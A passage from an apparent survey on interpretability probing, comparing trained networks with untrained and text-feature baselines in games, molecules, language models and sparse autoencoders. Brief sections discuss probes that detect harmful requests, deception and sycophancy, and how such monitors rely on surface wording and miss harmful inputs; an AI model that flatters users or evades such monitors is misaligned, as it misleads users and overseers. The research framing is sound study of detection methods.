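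The best support for TCAV comes from networks with different training histories. Kim and colleagues trained several image classifiers on photographs with captions written into them. In some training sets every caption named the right class, while in others some were wrong. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores for the picture and the caption agreed closely with the results. The networks all had the same architecture, so the differences between their scores must have come from training.

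## Where does training add much, and where does it add nothing? Board games, plans, maps and molecules

A short computer program can often label a board position or a molecule exactly, whereas regions of a photograph have to be marked by hand. The program also shows how much computation is needed to get from a network's input to the concept, which is a fairly good guide to how much training adds to a probe's score.

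### Othello: where the discs are and what colour they are

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own turns the trapped discs over, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training set excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

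They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The table shows the error rates in per cent across the network's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

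Even with random weights, the error is far below 47%. Li and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a random network preserves some information about the moves. They also point out that whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the input, because a tile is occupied if someone has played there. Random attention blends its inputs together. This made phonemes hard to recover from an untrained speech transformer, but a blend of all the moves so far still contains the set of tiles played.

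The probes' score on the untrained network could come entirely from detecting which tiles are occupied. About 47% of tiles are, so a probe that identified them perfectly but guessed their colours would be wrong on half of them, or 23.5% of all tiles. No probe on the untrained network had a lower error rate than that, and neither did the linear probes on the network trained on championship games.

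Colour is much harder to work out than occupancy because it depends on the order of the moves and on every capture. Training the network cut the hidden-layer probe's error in the seventh layer from 26.2% to 1.7%. The same probe, given the same labels, failed on the random network, which suggests that it did not learn the rules of Othello from the labels. The untrained baseline is most useful for testing this kind of explanation. A probe on the raw list of moves would be a good second baseline, because random layers may scramble the order of the moves.

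*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents the board in a simple linear form if the discs are labelled "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent". Li and colleagues had labelled them "black" and "white", and concluded from the linear results that the network had no such representation. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. This has the same form as exclusive or, which no linear probe can compute from its two inputs. The linear probe's small gain from training was therefore due largely to the choice of labels, and a small gain on one version of a concept does not rule out a large gain on a closely related one.

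Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output for one tile changed to a different colour. The network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board, which suggests that it uses the information the probe reads. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and Llama 2, on the game and found that they had learned very similar board features.

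### Chess: piece counts and threats

Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, while AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, receives the board directly. AlphaZero's chess network learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps.

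Some of the labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from games between people. For numerical concepts, the score is *r*², the share of the variation that the probe explains.

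The study has two explicit controls, a probe on the raw board and a probe trained to predict random numbers. The raw board is not quite a fair comparison because it has only 7,616 numbers, while each layer has 16,384 activations, and by Cover's theorem the extra dimensions alone make the labels easier to fit. McGrath and colleagues mention that even an untrained network adds many dimensions. They also probed the network from its random initial weights onward, so the scores from the start of training serve as an untrained baseline of the same width.

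At every stage of training, probes could use either the raw board or any layer to predict how many pieces each player has. The input marks the positions of each type of piece separately for each player, so a probe only has to add up the marks, and a high score on this concept is not evidence of learning.

By contrast, probes for Stockfish's overall score for a position did very badly at the start of training. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps their *r*² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Probes also became accurate at predicting whether the opponent threatens checkmate, which requires working out the opponent's possible replies. For many concepts, the probes began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on one set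 of random weights.

Scores for threats generally rose over the early layers. This alone is weak evidence of learning, because the architecture could contribute to it. Each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so connecting a bishop with a queen on the other side of the board takes several layers, whatever the weights are. The rise during training at a fixed layer is better evidence, because the architecture stays the same.

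One gain from training may be partly due to the type of probe used. The difference between the two players' piece counts became predictable only after training, although each count was predictable before it. McGrath and colleagues penalised large weights so that the probes would use few activations, and they think this kept the probes from adding up information from the whole board. After training, the later layers contain the difference in a compact form that a sparse probe can use. A less restricted probe might have shown a smaller gain.

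Scores for threats and for the balance of pieces peaked at an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply, so comparing only the last layers would underestimate what training added. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard to predict at every layer and stage, either because the network does not represent them or because the penalty on the probe's weights hid them.

### Sokoban: what the agent will do next

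The labels in Othello and chess depend only on the position. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead probed a network for its own future behaviour. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

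For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe chose among four directions and "never", which was the right answer for most squares. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, gives all five answers equal weight, and has a maximum of 1.

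Their baseline applies the same probe to the raw observation, a symbolic description of the current board, rather than to an untrained network. The table gives the scores averaged over the five answers and, for the trained agent, the range across its three layers.

| Concept | Squares the probe uses | Raw board | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the agent's next step onto the square | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80–0.86 |
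| | 3 × 3 | 0.46 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Direction of the next push off the square | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87–0.93 |
| | 3 × 3 | 0.52 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is very weak. It gets seven numbers that describe what is on a single square, with no information about the walls, boxes and targets around it. For both concepts, it never predicted up, down or left correctly. Even with random weights, the agent's activations for the same square would combine information from a much larger area, because the network applies convolutions repeatedly and carries its state from step to step.

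The larger probes give a fairer comparison. When both probes could use nine squares, the gap between the agent and the raw board shrank by about a third. An untrained network might also beat the one-square baseline, since its activations would include information from neighbouring squares. An untrained network is unlikely to close the remaining gap of more than 0.4, because the right direction often depends on a route across the whole maze. Still, the table measures the combined effect of architecture and training.

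To run the missing baseline, researchers would have to record the trained agent's games and feed them to a network with random weights, which keeps the labels the same. If an untrained agent played its own games, it would move at random, and a probe for its future moves would fail simply because those moves are unpredictable.

Bush and colleagues repeated their probes every million steps for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training steps. The scores rose a great deal over this period, which is good evidence that training contributed. But the rise doesn't cleanly measure that contribution, because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changed between checkpoints. The scores rose at about the time the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time before its first move.

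Bush and colleagues also used probes with access to the whole board to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better on the agent's activations than on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans square by square rather than as a numbered list of actions.

They then added the probes' concept vectors to the activations to steer the agent onto a longer route than it would normally take. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box. Vectors from randomly initialised probes worked in at most 34%. This comparison randomises the probes but keeps the trained agent, so it supports the claim that the agent uses these directions but does not measure the gain from training the agent.

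### Places and dates in language models

A Sokoban board contains everything needed to solve the puzzle, but a town's name usually doesn't contain its location, so a network has to have learned it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama 2 models on the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for 39,585 places around the world and year of death for 37,539 historical figures.

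The scores are *R*² on held-out names, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Places worldwide | New York City | Historical figures | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.645 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark did not report results for an untrained network or for a probe trained on the names alone. Both baselines would be useful because names can reveal locations. About a quarter of the worldwide entries came with a state or province, which the researchers moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples could learn from them where Iowa is, even if the network's weights were random.

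*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later came closest to an untrained baseline by probing the output of random layers for the coordinates of places. But the network was not fully untrained, because those layers received embeddings already trained on text.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the map came from the probe rather than the model. A model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the labels. They therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put unseen countries in the right direction but not in the right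 position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography beyond country membership. Leaving out whole centuries hardly affected the results for historical figures.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the same places and people with a stronger input baseline. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which summarise the words each word tends to appear with and are the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. That is more than half of Llama 2's *R*², without any network processing the name. The static vectors were also at a disadvantage because they have only 300 numbers each, while the activations of the smallest Llama 2 model have 4,096.

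A name such as "Springfield" is ambiguous, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each about one specific place or person. On the entries that had such vectors, they matched Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model for predicting year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B for predicting coordinates. The language models beat averaged word vectors mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method was poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century.

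Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had found something similar with smaller models in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They compared BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with static vectors on 3,527 cities, using shuffled coordinates as a control. With a linear probe, the static vectors cut the average error by 50% relative to the control, the larger BERT by 56% and GPT-2 by 36%. With a hidden-layer probe, the static vectors did best. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the limited results to the size of the models, and Llama 2's lead over averaged word vectors gives that explanation some support.

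The static vectors were themselves trained on billions of words, so these results don't show that training adds nothing. They suggest that much of what training adds could come from associations between words rather than from anything like a map. A test with an untrained network and random word vectors would instead measure how much of the score a probe can get from the spelling of names and its own labels.

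### Molecules: eleven properties and almost no gain

SynFlowNet is a network that designs molecules by starting from chemicals that can be bought and adding to them step by step, using known reactions. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a version that had learned to produce molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which combines several chemical properties. The August 2026 version of their study has one of the most complete sets of baselines for any network in this section.

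They took the network's activations for 32,054 molecules, 256 numbers per molecule, and trained linear probes for eleven properties. Four are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the molecule contains a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). The other seven are numbers, such as weight, polarity and drug-likeness. Size and weight are practically the same measurement, so there are effectively ten properties.

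Most of the probes' scores look high. The probes explained 99.6% of the variation in size and identified halogens almost perfectly, but they explained only 58.6% of the variation in drug-likeness. With random labels, the yes-or-no probes scored between 0.49 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they had not simply memorised the training examples.

Then A S and colleagues built the same network with random weights and repeated the probes on the same molecules. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, and slightly better on size and weight. Training helped most with flexibility, which depends on how many bonds can rotate. The untrained network scored 0.581 on drug-likeness, and training added 0.005, although the trained network had learned to maximise that property.

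The input baseline consisted of simple counts, such as the number of rings, and a molecular fingerprint, which records the small groups of atoms a molecule contains. The researchers removed any count that would have directly revealed the answer. When they split the molecules at random into training and test sets, this baseline did better than the trained network on four properties. Its largest lead was 0.202, for flexibility, while the trained network's largest lead was 0.036, for a crude measure of complexity based on rings.

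A random division can flatter a probe, because molecules from the same generator often share a scaffold, the framework of rings that the rest of the molecule hangs from. A S and colleagues therefore repeated the probes with no scaffold in both the training and the test set. These are the results for drug-likeness:

| What the probe uses | Random split | Split by scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and fingerprint | 0.612 | 0.568 |
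| Trained network | 0.586 | 0.587 |
| Untrained network | 0.581 | not tested |

On the harder test, the trained network overtook the fingerprint. It was ahead on six of the eleven properties, level on two and behind on three. This lead may not show that the network learned chemistry that carries over to new kinds of molecule, because an untrained network might hold up just as well. The fingerprint depends on exact fragments, many of which may not appear in the training set, while a graph network combines information about atoms and their neighbours even with random weights. A S and colleagues expect the untrained network to do as well as the trained one on this test but have not run it.

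The study used only one random initialisation and one trained network, of which only the activations survive. The untrained network's drug-likeness score was 0.581 ± 0.016, but that spread comes from dividing the molecules differently, not from different random weights. With one network of each kind, the study can't show whether the 0.036 for flexibility is a real gain. It is much stronger evidence that training made no large difference, since otherwise the random weights would have to be unusually lucky to score nearly the same as the trained ones on every property.

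A S and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations, and probes with several hidden layers to detect 40 chemical groups. The probes' scores ranged from 0.83 for ketones to 1.00 for several other groups. They did not repeat either experiment on the untrained network, and they warn readers not to attribute the results to learning.

Unlike the untrained network, the trained SynFlowNet generates drug-like molecules that chemists could make. A S and colleagues conclude that this family of probes is insensitive to what training accomplished, not that SynFlowNet learned nothing.

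### How far is the concept from the input?

We can compare these cases by the steps a program would need to compute the label from the network's input.

| Concept | Input | What a program would have to do | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Othello tile is occupied | List of moves | Check whether anyone played there | Probably small |
| An Othello disc is black | List of moves | Replay every capture in order | Large |
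| A player's number of chess pieces | Board | Add them up | None |
| The opponent threatens checkmate | Board | Work out the possible replies | Large |
| A box will move left in Sokoban | Board | Solve the puzzle as the agent would | Probably large |
| The coordinates of a town | Name | Look them up elsewhere | Probably large |
| The weight of a molecule | Atoms and bonds | Add up the atoms | None |
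| The drug-likeness of a molecule | Atoms and bonds | Combine several properties with nonlinear formulas | Almost none |

If a program can compute a concept just by checking or adding, the concept is close to a linear function of the input. Random layers usually preserve enough of the input for a probe to do the adding, so the untrained score is already high and training can add little. If the program needs many dependent steps, random features are unlikely to include the right combination. If it has to look something up, the answer is not in the input, and a probe on an untrained network can use only the clues in the name and what it learns from the labels it is trained on.

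Drug-likeness fits this pattern less well. The untrained network left 42% of the variation unexplained, so training could have improved the score considerably. The fingerprint baseline did only slightly better, with an *R*² of 0.612. A S and colleagues attribute this to the linear probe, which cannot reproduce the nonlinear formula for drug-likeness. A trained network could in principle have computed drug-likeness itself in a form that a linear probe can read, but SynFlowNet apparently did not.

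The reason may lie in what each network has to output. Othello-GPT can't reliably pick legal moves without some equivalent of the discs' colours, and AlphaZero has to estimate who is winning. SynFlowNet only has to choose the next step in building a molecule. It could produce more drug-like molecules by favouring certain ingredients and reactions, without calculating how drug-like the results are. A S and colleagues note that none of their probes tests how the network chooses its actions, the task it was trained for. A probe for the next reaction the network will choose might therefore show a much larger gain from training.

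## Do probes for truth, harm or memorised test items beat simple text features?

For concepts such as truth and harm, people or language models usually write the examples, and how they write them can reveal the label. Suppose a probe is meant to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. If most of the questions the model gets wrong are about events after its training data ended, the probe can score well just by detecting "2025" in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore requires such a probe to beat a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic, length and keywords. It notes that most probing studies omit this control.

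### Building a text baseline

The simplest text baseline is a classifier trained on word counts. Researchers count how often each word or short run of words (an n-gram) appears in each text, usually giving rare words more weight. They train and test the classifier on the same examples and labels as the probe. Counting runs of characters also captures spelling and punctuation. Researchers can also average the model's embeddings over the text, before any layer has combined the words.

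A short list of features makes it easier to see which ones predict the label. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in a version with one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. A linear classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions, using six features of the answer, including its length, hedging words and number of negations. It relied mainly on the negations, which is partly to be expected, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and made-up answers, where the most telling feature was length. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative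 one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The text contains everything the model received, so a text baseline doesn't measure how much information is in the input. It measures how much a simple classifier can learn from the probe's own labelled examples. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tries several linear and nonlinear classifiers, calls the score of the best one the floor, and reports

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

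where the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. A poor text classifier lowers the floor and flatters the probe.

Some researchers compare probes with a second language model that reads the text, as *Caught in the Act* (2025) does for deceptive arguments. This is useful for choosing a detector. But the second model may have learned to recognise deception in its own training, so a probe that performs worse than it may still be detecting something the probed model learned.

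### Requests that look harmful

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. The malicious and ordinary requests came from different collections. On held-out requests from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word or n-gram, scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of collections.

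The probes did much worse on malicious requests from collections they had not been trained on, detecting between 0% and 43% of them. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified these new requests as benign only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

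These results are strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. If almost every training request with a certain phrasing is malicious, phrasing and harm fit the labels about equally well, so the probe can't learn which one the researchers meant. When asked directly, the same models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly. Probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on the original collections, which also suggests those collections were easy to tell apart. The Naive Bayes comparison covers only requests from the same collections, so it doesn't show whether word counts would have transferred better.

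Probes have a larger advantage over text classifiers when both classes contain alarming words. The XSTest collection pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones such as "How to kill a Python process". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the best text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, while probes on four families of models reached 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, a collection by different authors, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, a lead of as little as 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes would have blocked about a third of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes had learned more than individual words, but they had not learned a reliable concept of harm.

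Probes have also beaten word counts on related tasks:

- *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both kinds of classifier on synthetic conversations, and the word-count classifier did significantly worse on other datasets.
- *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of them, and in each of six comparisons the text baseline caught at least 21.6 percentage points fewer.
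- *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right about the capability in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text baselines.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes for types of reasoning step beat word counts overall, but not for steps that break a problem into parts, because models tend to introduce those with stock phrases.

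### True statements

The evidence that probes beat simple text features is stronger for truth than for harm. Garg computed text baselines for several published probes, including those Marks and Tegmark trained on simple statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada". On most of their datasets, a classifier that saw only the text scored close to chance. The exceptions were statements about which of two numbers is larger, where it scored 0.97 to 0.99, presumably by learning which number words are large.

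Training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another is more informative, because clues in the wording seldom carry over. The table gives some of Garg's results. The probes for places and people come from Gurnee and Tegmark.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Text alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: trained on numbers, tested on Spanish–English translations | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
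| Truth: trained on cities, tested on negated translations | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| A chatbot user's age, gender, education or social status | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Coordinates of places worldwide | *R*² | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death of historical figures | *R*² | 0.60 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | *R*² | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |

In the first row, the truth probes closed about 94% of the gap between the text baseline and a perfect score. The probes for user attributes hardly improved on the text baseline. A language model had played a user with a given attribute and was supposed to reveal it, so those conversations can't show whether the probed model also represents the attribute. The New York probes did no better than predictions from the spelling of the names, which often include a borough or a street number.

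A truth probe might still be measuring how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using an artificial world, because in natural text truth is mixed up with style, topic and frequency. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 probes on a chat version of Llama 2 and used TruthfulQA, which includes plausible but false answers, to separate truth from likelihood. Of the probes that transferred well to other datasets, 94.6% appeared to measure more than likelihood. Namjoo and colleagues' findings make this result less convincing, since a probe that responds to negation could also do well on TruthfulQA.

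Negated statements are a better test because true ones tend to be less likely sentences than false ones such as "The city of Beijing is not in China." In a discussion of the same experiments, a researcher reported a correlation between truth and likelihood of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Truth probes on Llama 2 still often transferred to these sets, which a probe for likelihood should not do.

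Probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can be only slightly better than simple text features. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), weighted word counts reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97. Probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on a Llama model and 0.01 to 0.03 higher on a Gemma model.

### Combinations of words

A probe can beat a linear word-count classifier and still rely only on words. For example, a film review might be followed by "The sentiment of this review is positive" or "The sentiment of this review is negative". Whether the last sentence is correct depends on a combination of words, such as "great" in the review and "positive" at the end. A linear classifier on word counts can't compute this because it is an exclusive-or relationship. If the model's activations make such combinations linearly readable, a linear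 probe can use them even if the model has no general representation of truth.

A forum exchange, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, suggests that probes sometimes beat simple text features. Rohin Shah had argued that language models might make the exclusive or (XOR) of two features readable even when they have no obvious use for it. The post's author found this implausible and tried to disprove it with LLaMA-2-13B, using 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Probes on layer 14 could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not", and the author conceded that Shah was right.

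The author then shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight tables and repeated the experiment. Like a resampled network, the shuffled model keeps the overall size of the trained weights but loses what training stored in their arrangement. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a given word always has the same vector. They predicted the exclusive or of the two no better than the rule "at least one of the words is present", which gets 75% right because it fails only when both are present. They also could not tell true statements from false ones. Together with the text baselines near 50%, this is good evidence that training made the truth of such statements decodable.

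Random ReLU units can compute exclusive or, but a large model's activations also vary in many other ways. The probe had only 2,400 training examples for 5,120 dimensions, so it could fit almost any labels without finding a rule that worked on new statements. A commenter's small simulation supports this explanation of the result. In random ReLU layers, the exclusive or of two input features became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature, which presumably made the signal stronger.

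The participants offered several explanations for the trained model:

- It may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds them up. The author thought this the most likely.
- Features may interfere with each other. If the same attention head carries both "Alice" and "not", it may represent each a little differently when the other is present.
- Early layers may compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

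Nobody tested these against each other, and the effect may not be general. In a preliminary attempt with another model, a commenter could read each of two features with over 90% accuracy but could read their exclusive or (XOR) with at most 75% accuracy.

Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, although a probe that had learned nothing should score about 50%. The likely cause was how the author split the data. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If all five true ones and three of the false ones end up in the training set, a probe may learn that "India" suggests a true statement. It would then get both test statements wrong, because both are false. Keeping each statement and its negation on the same side of the split would prevent this, as Namjoo and colleagues did with their pairs of answers. The author repeated the experiment with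 10,000 inputs of another kind, mainly to check that such low scores did not recur.

### Memorised test items

If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions, the model's score may reflect memory rather than ability. Researchers have tried to detect this by training probes to separate texts the model has seen from texts it hasn't, but a probe will use any difference between the two sets. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this task, the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, so they also differ in topic.

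Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires a probe to beat both random labels and a surface classifier. The surface classifier uses averaged embeddings, character n-grams, simple statistics such as length, and how predictable the text is to a different language model. The probe reads the activations after the question but before the answer, since otherwise it could detect whether the model knows the answer. For each layer ℓ, the excess separability is

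Δ_ℓ = *A*_ℓ − *A*_surface,

where *A*_ℓ is the probe's accuracy and *A*_surface the surface classifier's.

This difference was unusable as a test. In simulations without any memorisation, the largest excess across layers gave false alarms 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, but 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With only a few hundred examples, the extra features made the surface classifier less accurate, which made the probe look better. The same could happen in any study that compares a probe with a large table of n-gram counts.

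Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth, using weights *w*_ℓ that add up to zero:

Σ *w*_ℓ(*A*_ℓ − *A*_surface) = Σ *w*_ℓ*A*_ℓ.

The surface score cancels out, but surface differences can become easier or harder to detect from layer to layer. The procedure therefore repeats the calculation for a placebo comparison between two groups of unseen texts that differ on the surface, and subtracts that value. Finally, it refits the probe on shuffled labels many times to estimate how large the final result could be by chance.

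| Comparison | Tests | Surface classifier's accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, older and newer texts | 2 | 0.855–0.856 | No verdict, because the texts differ too much |
| Training and held-out parts of the Pile, a large text collection | 4 | 0.490–0.521 | Nothing detected |
| Test questions deliberately added to a model's training data, and others left out at random | 4 | 0.508–0.515 | Nothing established |

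The last comparison is the cleanest because the questions the model saw were chosen at random. One of its four tests gave *p* = 0.0075, which would normally count as a detection, but that test used questions the model had seen 7 times, and questions it had seen 50 times gave no significant result. The placebo was also unreliable, because choosing its two groups differently changed the result 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as shuffling the labels did. After allowing for that, *p* rose to 0.0745, and Braun issued no verdict.

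This does not rule out an internal signal for familiar text. The clean comparison used a single model with 1.4 billion parameters, and in simulations the test reliably detected only differences of at least about one to two percentage points. An earlier activation probe also did poorly on deliberately added questions, with AUCs of 0.540 and 0.519 for questions the model had seen once or twice. The same probe had reached 0.698 on WikiMIA, where the age of the texts could account for its success.

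## Do automatic scores for sparse features distinguish trained from random transformers?

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so giveaways in labelled examples cannot affect what it learns. Researchers hope that each entry in its dictionary, called a feature, corresponds to something the network represents. A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, and researchers need a way to tell whether they mean anything. One common score measures how well a language model can describe when a feature is active. Another measures how well single features predict labelled concepts, so giveaways in the labelled examples can affect it. Either score can be high because of what the network learned or because the features track simple patterns in the text, so both need the same baselines as probes.

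### How a description gets its score

*Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes an early procedure for scoring features automatically. For each feature, the researchers collected the 20 text fragments, out of 50,000, where its average activation was highest. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with the feature's activation on every token (a word or part of a word), and GPT-4 suggested an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

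Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, a method that takes less compute. A language model, in their case Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, first writes a description of the feature. It then reads passages in which some tokens are marked and uses the description to judge for each passage whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5.

A description can score well without being quite right. In a transformer whose layers all had random weights, one feature fired on the word "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand". Its description mentioned body parts and objects held in the hand, but it still scored 0.917, presumably because anyone who reads it will look for the word "hand".

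### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia models in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a resampled model with new random embeddings
- a resampled model that kept the trained embeddings
- the "step-0" model, with the weights Pythia had just before training began
- a noise version, which kept all the trained weights but received a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so that "table" never looked the same twice

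They trained a separate autoencoder on each version, at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest, using 100 million tokens of text. They then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random versions about as well as those of the trained one. When Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead, the pattern was the same in the two sizes they tried. The resampled models were more similar to the trained one than the step-0 models were, which they attribute to the size of the weights.

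The noise version is the most informative of the five because it is the only one with trained weights and bad scores. Trained layers were therefore not enough to produce features that a language model could describe, and the versions with random layers produced such features anyway. In the trained model and the three random versions, but not in the noise version, a given token always enters the network as the same vector, which can identify the token even if the vector is random.

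Description scores were also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried a tiny dictionary, with twice as many entries as the activations have dimensions and only four active at a time. It was clearly worse than the full-sized dictionary at reconstructing the activations, but its description scores were similar. Such scores are therefore unlikely to be a sensitive test of the network the autoencoder was trained on.

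### How many tokens does a feature respond to?

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each token across the examples where it was most active. If *p*ₜ is the share that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

−Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ.

Entropy is zero if the feature fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased from early to late layers. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not increase with depth.

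Heap and colleagues also published randomly chosen individual features from the largest model. The table shows averages for ten features from each of three versions of that model, with two features each from layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16.

| Version | Description score | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Resampled, with trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
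| Noise | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

These averages are rough because they cover so few features, but they fit the pattern in the full results. In another random sample, each of the nine features from the random versions fired on a single token, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "Stark". The "Stark" feature fired on Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

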